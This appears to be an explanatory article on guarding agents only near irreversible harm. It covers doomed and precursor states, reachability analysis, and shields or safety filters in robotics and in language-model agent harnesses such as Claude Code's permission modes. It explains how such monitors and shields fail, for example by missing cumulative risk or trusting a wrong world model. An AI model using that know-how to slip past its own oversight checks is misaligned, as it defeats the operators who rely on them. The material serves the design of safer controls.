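# Concentrating caution on the states next to irreversible harm

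## What does it mean to guard only the states next to irreversible harm?

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a robot or a program that trades shares or edits files. Some of an agent's actions can do irreversible harm, so whoever runs it has to decide how much to restrict it. They can restrict it everywhere, or they can leave it free in most situations and impose strict rules only where a wrong action could cause such harm. Engineers developed the second approach in control theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Developers now apply it to software agents built on language models, which delete files, make payments and send messages.

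### States, actions and policies

Suppose a company asks a software agent to tidy its files. The agent starts by working on a copy. To apply its changes to the live data, it needs a password that also lets it delete that data, which has no backup. Deletions wait briefly in a queue before they run.

| State | Situation | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | It works on a copy | Work (stay in A), or fetch the password (go to B) |
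| B | It holds the password to the live data | Work (stay in B), give the password back (return to A), or delete (go to C) |
| C | A deletion of the live data is in the queue | Cancel (back to B if the cancellation gets through in time, otherwise H), or wait (go to H) |
| H | The live data is gone | Nothing that brings it back |

A state is everything about a situation that determines what each action can lead to next. Whether the agent has the password is part of the state because it changes what the agent can do, but the colour of the folder icons is not. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to choose its actions. An example is "Work in A until the new arrangement passes its checks, then fetch the password, move the files and give the password back". Choosing actions at random is also a policy.

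The agent in this example runs on a language model, which only produces text. The model becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. The developer Simon Willison defines such an agent on his weblog as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool call is a request to run an outside function, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The agent scaffold is the software around the model that passes on these calls, keeps the model's context (the text it works from) and enforces permissions. Many writers now call this software a harness. Some keep "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before the model runs, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees and which tools it may call. That makes it the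 natural place for a gate, a check that allows a tool call, refuses it or asks a person first.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides a language-model agent's state into the agent's own context and the outside world. The scaffold can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest text, but only some changes to the outside world can be undone. For example, removing the record of a deletion from the agent's context does not restore the deleted files.

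### Why an agent tries things, and when it must not

Exploration means taking actions that don't look best given what the agent knows, in order to learn from the results. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), every autonomous learner must sometimes explore. The need is clearest for an agent that starts with no information about its task.

Language-model agents explore as well, often within a single job. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes typical exploratory steps, such as looking over a set of files before knowing which ones matter, testing a reasonable guess that turns out wrong, and running a command whose failure reveals a missing tool or a bad path. Willison describes coding agents as brute-force tools that often reach a solution by iterating towards a clear goal. An agent that could take no step that might fail would lose most of this ability. In state A, the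 file-tidying agent can misname ten thousand files, notice the mistake, and start again from a fresh copy with almost nothing lost.

All of that relies on the agent being able to try again. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the word "catastrophe" for an error that the agent cannot make up for later. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, and that this assumption allows an algorithm to try every behaviour. The usual technical form of the assumption is ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other by taking suitable actions. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems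 would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent.

Dropping the assumption has harsh consequences for agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided no course of action in its true environment yields near-maximal reward forever. To have the guarantee, the agent must never stop trying everything, because it can never rule out that some neglected option is now the best. If destruction stays within reach, one of those tries eventually causes it. Otherwise, destruction becomes unreachable, which is what incapacitation means in the proof. For an agent in the real world, that would be a great loss of ability.

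Average reward per trip can hide the risk of permanent loss. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with a bystander wrecking the robot permanently. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. On average it completes 99 deliveries before it is wrecked, worth 8,910 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The robot would need a strict rule only at the turning into the crowd, and could still experiment with its speed, its loading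 or the order of its stops.

Guarding only these states requires knowing beforehand which ones they are. In Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent faces two untried actions that it cannot tell apart. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but neglecting it could mean missing the high reward. Software agents face the same problem. A prompt in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tells language-model agents to explore by executing actions instead of assuming how they behave, and to "track which actions are reversible vs irreversible". That is sound advice in a test environment, but on a company's live data, an agent following it would learn that a deletion is final only by losing the data. The agent therefore has to learn where the danger lies from another source, such as a simulator, a written rule or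 a person it can ask.

### Caution everywhere, nowhere, or near the harm

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has offered three settings that distribute caution differently. When *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the newest, the default setting still asked users to approve every file write and shell command. This default applies caution everywhere, which keeps a person involved in each step but prevents users from starting a long task and walking away. The repeated prompts also wear users out. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, but Anthropic takes so high a rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

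Users can also turn off permission checks in every state, with an option whose name includes the words "dangerously skip permissions". The agent then runs whatever it decides to run. Willison calls this "YOLO mode" and writes about the joy of using it, but warns that agents are inherently dangerous. Anthropic advises against it outside isolated environments, but also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start this way. The setting suits state A, where the agent can damage only a copy, but in state B it leaves the company's data to the agent's judgement at every step.

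Anthropic's auto mode applies caution near irreversible harm. An automated classifier checks each tool call before it runs and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, while the rest go ahead. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

Robotics has used versions of this approach for longer. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) describes a grid-world agent that explores at random until a classifier flags its state as one from which it could hit a moving obstacle within two steps. A fixed safe policy then takes over and makes the agent either stand still or move out of the way. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and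 Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) compares the aim to the skill of a hiker who can go where she likes on unknown ground because she knows how to keep her footing.

In both the coding tool and the grid world, the agent is monitored at every step, because otherwise its approach to danger would go undetected, but the restrictions apply only near danger. This leaves the agent freer and requires less human attention, but it reduces computation much less.

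### The four regions and the bet

Which states count as "near the harm" depends on how much risk the operator will accept, so the definitions below assume a maximum acceptable probability that the harm ever happens.

- A harm state is one in which the irreversible harm has happened. No later action leads out of it. In the example this is H.
- A doomed state is one in which the harm has not happened yet, but no choice of actions can keep its probability within the tolerated limit.
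- The precursor region consists of the states that are not doomed but offer at least one action leading into a doomed state or a harm state. Strict control belongs here.
- The free region is everything else. No single action there leads into a doomed or harm state.

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) classifies the states of an industrial plant in nearly the same way. It calls a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that damage will never follow. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but offers an action that causes the damage or could lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. Because the scheme requires a guarantee, it corresponds to a tolerated limit of zero.

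At that limit, an agent in the free region may take any action, even a random one, and the worst that can happen is that it enters the precursor region. The strict rules begin there, and the agent can always obey them, because a state from which every action led to doom or harm would itself be doomed. So an agent that starts in the free region never reaches the harm if a check blocks the bad actions in the precursor region. With a limit above zero, the argument needs more care, since small risks add up over many steps.

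The argument holds whatever the size of the regions, but the approach is useful only if every route to the harm passes through a small set of states and the check can recognise those states before the agent acts in them. If the precursor region covered almost every state, the agent would have to be cautious almost everywhere. The check would rarely trigger caution if it couldn't recognise the region in time.

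There is a decent argument that the precursor region is small for physical machines. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained game-playing agents to avoid what they called danger states. They concede that every state would be a danger state if any state could follow any other, but argue that physical environments don't work that way, since a car cannot be parked one second and underwater the next. Software can change that abruptly. A single shell command can erase a disk, as quickly on the first step of a task as on the last. In the file-tidying example, the password separates A from the harm, and the company put that barrier there. If the company had left the password in the copied folder, the agent would have held it from the start and there would have been no state A. The size of the precursor region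 for software agents therefore depends partly on design.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls and had to judge each one without seeing the sequence that led up to it. The low rate is encouraging, but it covers only the actions agents took, while the bet concerns all the actions open to them. An agent that could delete a database at any moment but never did would add nothing to the 0.8%, although every one of its states would belong to the precursor region.

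### Guarding the wrong state

A common mistake is to guard only the state next to the harm. In the example, that state is C, where the deletion is already queued and the next step can destroy the data. A rule to always cancel at C, rather than wait, helps only as far as cancelling works. If cancellations fail more often than the company can tolerate, C is doomed, and a guard there has no acceptable action to enforce. The last state with an acceptable choice is then B, where the action to block is "delete".

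Doomed states are easy to miss because they can look normal. Hans and colleagues showed this with a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel produces more power but can also amplify a humming in the combustion chamber that damages the machine. The fuel level runs from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by only 0.05 at each step. The humming is then roughly multiplied by twice the new level, so it grows whenever the fuel is above one half. At a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming of 1, the reward is close to the highest the turbine can give. Yet even if the controller starts cutting fuel at once and never stops, the humming climbs to 1.8, 3.1, 4.9, 7.3 and 10.3, the last of which exceeds the damage threshold. No other sequence of actions does better. A guard that watched for dangerous humming would have raised the alarm several steps after damage became unavoidable. Similarly, the learned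 warning signal that Lipton and colleagues used seemed not to help when it covered only states from which catastrophe was already inevitable.

If cancellations in the file store almost never fail, the guard doesn't need to move further back than C. C is then an ordinary precursor state, and the rule "always cancel" is enough. B belongs to the free region, where a gate on every deletion would only slow the work. The boundaries among these four states therefore depend on how reliably cancellations succeed and how much risk the company will tolerate.

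## How far back from the harm must strict control begin?

Reachability analysis finds these boundaries by working backwards from the harm. It needs a model of the agent's situation, which lists the states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result. The procedure is simplest when the operator tolerates no risk.

### Working backwards

1. Put every harm state into a set.
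2. Add any state in which every available action has some chance of leading into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

Suppose cancellations in the file example sometimes fail. The set starts with H alone. C joins on the first pass, because waiting leads to H and cancelling may too. B does not join on the second pass, because the agent can keep working there or give the password back, and neither action leads to C or H. The procedure stops with C doomed. B is the precursor region, since its "delete" action leads into the set, and A is free.

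Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) gave an early account of this procedure for agents that share decisions with people in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. From June 2000, their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants to reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. Users could forbid a state, such as a meeting moved to noon. They could also forbid an action in a particular state, for example to make the assistant ask before deciding anything in the five minutes before a meeting. If these rules excluded every action in a state, the system also forbade that state and any action elsewhere that might lead to it. A rule about one state could therefore restrict the assistant several steps earlier.

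To prove that the assistants would obey, Scerri and colleagues sorted the states into layers by the fewest steps in which the assistant's policy could lead to a violation. Layer S0 contains the violations, S1 the states one step away, and so on. S∞ contains the states from which the policy never leads to a violation. In the file example, a policy that might fetch the password, delete the data and fail to cancel puts H in S0, C in S1, B in S2 and A in S3. A policy that never deletes puts both A and B in S∞. The layers depend only on the number of steps, not on probabilities, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance of immediate violation is in the same layer as a state where immediate violation is certain.

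### The same boundary in ecology, robotics and control

The computation can also start from the safe side. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, use this approach for miniature race cars that must stay on a track. The procedure starts with every state in which the car is on the track, removes each state from which no control input keeps the car inside the remaining set, and repeats until no more states are removed. The remaining states form the viability kernel, a concept from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes the kernel as the starting states from which some choice of controls can keep a system acceptable forever. At zero tolerance, every state outside the kernel is either doomed or already a harm state.

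*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the kernel to a lake beside a farm. The aim is to keep the lake from becoming eutrophic, or choked with algae, while keeping the farming sustainable. Any control is acceptable for the moment inside the kernel. The choice matters only at the boundary, beyond which even the most severe control comes too late. Because the lake changes continuously, the boundary can be infinitely thin. An agent that acts in steps needs a thicker boundary, the precursor region, so that no single action can jump across it.

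Roboticists call a doomed state an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as one from which the robot will eventually collide whatever path it follows. In *The region of inevitable collision*, Steven LaValle gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. He also works out a simpler case in which a vehicle can slow by at most one unit of speed per unit of time. Stopping from speed v then takes a distance of v²/2, so doubling the speed quadruples the length of the doomed region in front of the wall. A guard that always intervenes at the same distance would therefore brake slow vehicles earlier than necessary or fast ones too late.

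Control engineers often attach a number to each state instead of sorting the states into groups. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from the equation that the number satisfies, this is the safety value function:

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest future distance to failure

"Distance" can be any margin that is positive while all is well and negative after a failure. If V is negative, the state is doomed, because even the best policy ends in failure. The closest approach to failure happens either now or later, which gives a recursion:

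V(s) = the smaller of the distance now and the best V that any action can reach next

In LaValle's simple case, a vehicle moving towards a wall at speed v and distance d has V = d − v²/2. At speed 2 and distance 3, V is 1, so the vehicle can stop with one unit to spare. At speed 2 and distance 1, V is −1, so the vehicle can't stop in time, although it hasn't touched the wall. A monitor that measured only the current distance would still show one unit of room.

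This calculation treats disturbances as the moves of an opponent. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) give an example in which two aircraft fail if they come within five miles of each other horizontally. The analysis finds every state from which one aircraft could force such a failure, whatever the other did. That is reasonable when a pilot might do anything, but Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. In the file example, worst-case planning would count C as doomed even if only one cancellation in a million failed.

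### The lowest risk and the highest risk

An operator who can accept some risk needs probabilities. Two are useful, and both equal 1 in a harm state. In any other state s, the first is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve:

Lowest(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Lowest(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′ and weights its risk by the probability P that action a leads there. The second is the highest risk that any permitted behaviour can cause, and its formula differs only in taking the maximum:

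Highest(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Highest(s′)

A computer can solve either one by starting with 1 in the target states and 0 everywhere else, then applying the formula repeatedly, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes for the maximum. Starting from 0 matters because the equations can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest, as *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) notes. Here the correct lowest risk is 0 in both A and B, but 30% in both would also satisfy the equations, since working in B leads back to B.

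The doomed states are those where even the lowest achievable risk exceeds the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) also uses the lowest achievable risk to score single actions. It rates each action by the lowest risk achievable after it, and blocks those much riskier than the safest one available. This score assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, but an agent pursuing its own task may not.

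The highest risk doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can be used to test whether a set of restrictions is sufficient. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that would block an action if any later behaviour could make the probability of harm too large. With no restrictions in the file example, the highest risk is 100% in A, B and C, because an agent can fetch the password, delete the data and wait. The lowest risk in A and B is zero, and forbidding "delete" in B reduces the highest risk in both to zero as well.

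*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that an agent can keep switching between policies if it estimates risk from the policy it is currently following. In the paper's example, failure lies to the agent's left and the goal to its right, each move goes the intended way 70% of the time, and the agent may accept a risk of up to 85%. While its policy is to go right, one move left seems to carry a risk of 82%, because the estimate assumes that the agent will go right afterwards. The agent therefore switches to going left, which ends the episode sooner. But always going left carries a risk of 89%, so it switches back, and left looks acceptable again. Lee and colleagues prevent this by calculating the risk over one step, then two, and so on, and never readmitting an action that a shorter calculation ruled out.

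### The file example with a 10% limit

Suppose the company accepts a 10% chance of losing the live data during a job. If cancelling succeeds half the time, the lowest risk in C is 50%, so C is doomed. Control must start in B, where it only has to forbid "delete". The agent can still work there or give the password back, and A remains free.

If cancelling succeeds 95% of the time, the lowest risk in C is 5%. C is no longer doomed and can serve as the guarded state, with the rule "always cancel". But if B is left free, the agent can queue another deletion after each successful cancellation. The total risk grows with every visit to C and is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n visits.

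| Visits to C | Risk if 95% of cancellations succeed | Risk if 99% succeed | Risk if 99.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |

The highest-risk formula shows the same problem. If "always cancel" is the only restriction, the result for C rises each time the calculation is repeated, from 5% to 9.75% to 14.3%, and eventually approaches 100%. With a 95% success rate, the job therefore stays within the limit for only two visits, so the guard has to count deletions and forbid the third one in B.

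Many practical shields do not keep such a count. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers only the current state and ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable. In the file example, such a shield would calculate a 5% risk each time and never intervene. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a common type of shield allows two actions whose combined risk exceeds a 10% limit. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on which action the agent took first.

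Heck and colleagues also prove that, in general, a guard cannot both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy alone. In their example, the limit is 50%. The agent reaches one of two states with equal probability, and in each state one action is safe and another leads to certain harm. A policy that would take the harmful action in only one state stays within the limit and so counts as safe, while a policy that would take it in both always ends in harm. The guard can observe which state the agent has reached but not what it would have done in the other. It therefore has to forbid the harmful action in at least one state, which blocks some safe policy. Once the operator tolerates some risk, there may be several equally good boundaries, and someone has to choose one.

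The check must also cover enough future steps. If it covers only the next step, "delete" in B seems harmless, because the data is still there when the agent arrives in C. A check that covers two steps would detect the 50% risk. In Hans and colleagues' gas turbine, damage came five steps after it became unavoidable, so a check would have needed to cover at least five steps.

The size of the guarded region thus depends on how well recovery works, how much risk is tolerated, how long the agent runs, and how far ahead the check looks. A company can shrink the region by improving recovery, for example by making cancellations more reliable, but it also needs a trustworthy figure for that reliability. Where the only evidence is a log of past runs, a cautious method such as the one in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses worst-case probabilities instead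 of a single best guess.

### Too many states to compute

The calculation takes little computing time if the model is small enough to write down. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that a computer can find both the lowest and the highest probability in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If each variable takes 100 values, three variables give a million states, six give a trillion and ten give 10²⁰. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six variables. Bansal and colleagues describe a way to split some systems into smaller, overlapping parts, which made the calculation possible for a ten-variable model of a hovering quadrotor.

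Software has the same problem. A folder of 300 files, each either present or deleted, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

One remedy is to leave out of the model everything that does not affect the harm. Jansen and colleagues did this for the game Pac-Man and for robots in a warehouse. Their full model has to record which rewards the agent has already collected, and every additional reward doubles the number of states. This record does not affect whether the agent will collide with something, so they left it out of the safety calculation, which made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. For the files, it might be enough to record whether the data has a backup and whether the agent holds the password. But someone has to know beforehand which facts matter, and a wrong choice could leave a route to the harm out of the model.

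Grids also leave gaps, because a real car is rarely exactly at a grid point. Liniger and Lygeros treat the rounding error as an opponent that tries to push the car off the track. A grid point stays in their kernel only if the car can remain safe from every state in the surrounding cell, whatever this opponent does. In simulations and on the real track, the more cautious kernel made driving safer and laps slightly slower. Calculating the kernel takes considerable work, but they do it before the race, and the planner then saves work during the race by discarding any path that leaves the kernel. Early results suggested that this made planning about ten times faster.

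A neural network can also be trained to estimate V. DeepReach does this without a grid, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains. It samples states and adjusts the network until its output satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, starting from the end of the time window and gradually working backwards. The network still needs more data to locate the boundary accurately as the system becomes more complex. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) also finds that a learned value function can differ greatly from the true one even when its training error looks low. The paper proposes guiding the training with approximate solutions, then checking the result with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses test cases to estimate how large the errors are likely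 to be.

Reinforcement learning can estimate V as well, from experience or simulation. Ganai and colleagues list published results with states of up to 112 variables, including readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. But *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) points out that combining the two methods is not straightforward. Reinforcement learning normally uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight and makes the repeated updates settle down. A common discounted version of the recursion is:

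V(s) = (1 − γ) × distance now + γ × the smaller of the distance now and the best next V

Suppose the distance is 3 now, but the best next value is −1, so the state is doomed. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives −0.96, close to the correct value of −1. With γ = 0.7, it gives +0.2, and the doomed state looks safe. Discounting too strongly therefore makes the boundary appear closer to the harm than it is.

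### When the learned model is wrong

A robot that works from camera images may not have a usable list of variables. Some recent safety filters therefore do their reachability analysis inside a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen after each action. The world model compresses the images into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A classifier trained on recordings of successes and failures provides the "distance to failure", and reinforcement learning estimates V from futures predicted by the world model. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state that the robot's intended action would lead to, and allows the action if V there is high enough. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over.

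If the world model is wrong, V can be wrong too. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) propose measuring the error while the robot is working. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one inferred from the latest camera images. It uses the recent errors to set the size of a ball around the next prediction, then judges the intended action by the lowest V it can find inside that ball. Large errors widen the ball, so the fallback policy takes over earlier. When the predictions are accurate, the filter interferes little.

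The new filter was compared with three existing ones. LatentSafe relies on the world model as it is. UNISafe trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a sign of danger. ACoFi adjusts its safety threshold according to how well the learned value function agrees with its own training target. In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone it had never encountered, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. All three existing filters let it hit an obstacle. UNISafe's predictors were wrong but still agreed with one another, and ACoFi's value function stayed consistent with the faulty model it had learned from. The new filter detected the growing prediction error and steered the car away.

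In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one run, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while Cao and Bansal's filter pulled the arm back in time. When Cao and Bansal deliberately made the world model less accurate, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because it stalled the robot. Their filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

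In the final test, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, 480 runs in all. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact. Under familiar conditions, all four prevented many failures. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the camera images were ten steps old, the best of the older filters prevented 50% fewer failures than the new one. Delayed images can look ordinary, which may be why UNISafe's predictors did not disagree.

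The exact margins are uncertain because there were only 20 recordings of each kind per condition. The replays also followed recorded actions, so they could not show the stalling that UNISafe caused in simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

Cao and Bansal say that their method does not formally guarantee safety. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius of the ball, but not on how often the tomato lands on the floor. The proof assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration. With the settings from the tomato test, the limit is 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of only 75%.

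## How does a shield leave the agent free until danger is near?

A computed boundary prevents harm only if something enforces it while the agent is acting. Researchers in reinforcement learning call that component a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines it as an automatic process that monitors a running system and modifies its intended action when this seems necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Because the shield is separate from the agent, a developer can retrain or replace the agent and keep the same shield.

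### A monitor, an intervention rule and a fallback

A typical shield has three parts, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). The monitor scores the current state and the agent's proposed action. The intervention rule uses the score to allow or block the action, and the fallback policy supplies a replacement if the action is blocked. Suppose cancellations in the file example succeed only half the time, so that C, where a deletion is in the queue, is doomed. A shield for B then needs a monitor that recognises deletions, a rule that blocks them and allows every other tool call, and a fallback that gives the password back.

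*Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows that the safety guarantee holds for any fallback policy, even a crude one, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy will succeed. But a crude fallback leaves the agent less freedom. LaValle's simple vehicle can stop from speed 2 within 2 units if it brakes fully. A fallback that brakes half as hard needs 4 units, so the monitor has to take over twice as far from the wall.

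The monitor also has to allow for delays. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a safe takeover requires, including enough lead time for sensing and switching, and a rule for handing control back without constantly switching back and forth. If observations arrive late, the shield has to consider every state the system could have reached in the meantime. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to this case and tests them in driving simulators.

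### Limiting the choice or correcting it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In state B, a pre-shield would remove the delete function from the model's list of tools, while a post-shield would leave it there and block any call to it.

Heck and colleagues show how to convert each kind of shield into the other. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield if it offers the agent exactly the choices it would have left unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a safe replacement for each forbidden choice.

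*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Thea, which lets a language model control a robot through tool calls. Before the model chooses an action, the software adds the distances to nearby obstacles in four directions to the model's context, without restricting its choice. Before the robot moves, a post-shield takes a fresh reading, shortens any straight movement to the clear distance, and blocks navigation if no direction is open. The post-shield is ordinary code that the model "can neither skip nor persuade".

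*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) considers two ways to train an agent when a post-shield replaces the action it proposed. The training program can punish the proposed action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If it gives credit, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them, so in either case the shield has to stay on after training.

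*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticizes shields when the learner gets no signal that its action was rejected, because the learner then updates its policy as if it had chosen the safe action itself. The paper proposes making unsafe actions less likely instead of rejecting them outright, which gives up the strict guarantee but lets the designer balance safety against reward.

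### From a written rule to a set of permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues generate their shields automatically. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and has to learn by trial and error which water levels keep heating costs low. Building the shield takes five steps.

1. *Specification.* The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The tank must never run dry or overflow. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.
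2. *Model of the environment.* The designer describes everything the tank might do. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model contains no probabilities and nothing about energy.
3. *Safety game.* A program combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. In each turn, the environment makes any move that the model allows, and the controller then sets the valve. The environment wins if a rule is ever broken.
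4. *Winning region.* The program finds all states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.
5. *Permitted actions.* In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The finished shield doesn't let the controller open the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in. A tank at 95 litres whose valve has just opened could therefore overflow before the valve can close. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Between these levels, the controller is free to experiment as long as it follows the three-second rule.

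Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. In a driving simulation, a learner with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute. In an Atari submarine game, a shield prevented all violations without affecting the agent's performance.

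The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the water rose faster than the model allows, the controller would count as having won the game, and the shield would no longer block anything. An operator would need a separate alarm for that case.

### Shields that accept some risk

The water-tank shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a violation. Where few outcomes are certain, such a shield may block almost every action. Probabilistic shields block an action only if its risk is too high. That risk is usually the lowest chance of a violation that the agent can achieve after taking the action.

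The simplest version compares this risk with a fixed threshold. The relative rule that Jansen and colleagues use permits an action if

δ × risk of the action ≤ risk of the safest action

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. At 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The two rules can give opposite answers:

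| Risk of safest action | Risk of proposed action | Fixed threshold of 10% | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | Permits | Blocks |
| 4% | 7% | Permits | Permits |
| 30% | 30% | Blocks | Permits |
| 30% | 50% | Blocks | Permits |

The first row matches "delete" in state B when 95% of cancellations succeed. The relative rule blocks it because a risk-free alternative exists, even though the company would accept a 5% risk. In the third row, the fixed threshold blocks even the safest action, so the agent can do nothing. The relative rule always allows at least one action, but in a bad situation it also allows very risky ones.

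Neither rule limits the total risk over a whole job. Heck and colleagues therefore design shields that track the risk so far. Such a shield also has to assume how the agent would have acted if chance had led it elsewhere, such as to the other of the two states in their 50%-limit example.

An optimistic shield calculates as if the agent would have acted safely in the other state. It therefore permits the harmful action in both states, and an agent that always takes that action is certain to end in harm. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the other state would have led to harm, so it blocks the harmful action in both. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. Pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk, so accepting some risk gave the agent no extra freedom. They also build shields between these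 extremes from records of past behaviour. These shields keep risk within the limit and permit more actions, but may need large amounts of data.

### The least restrictive shield

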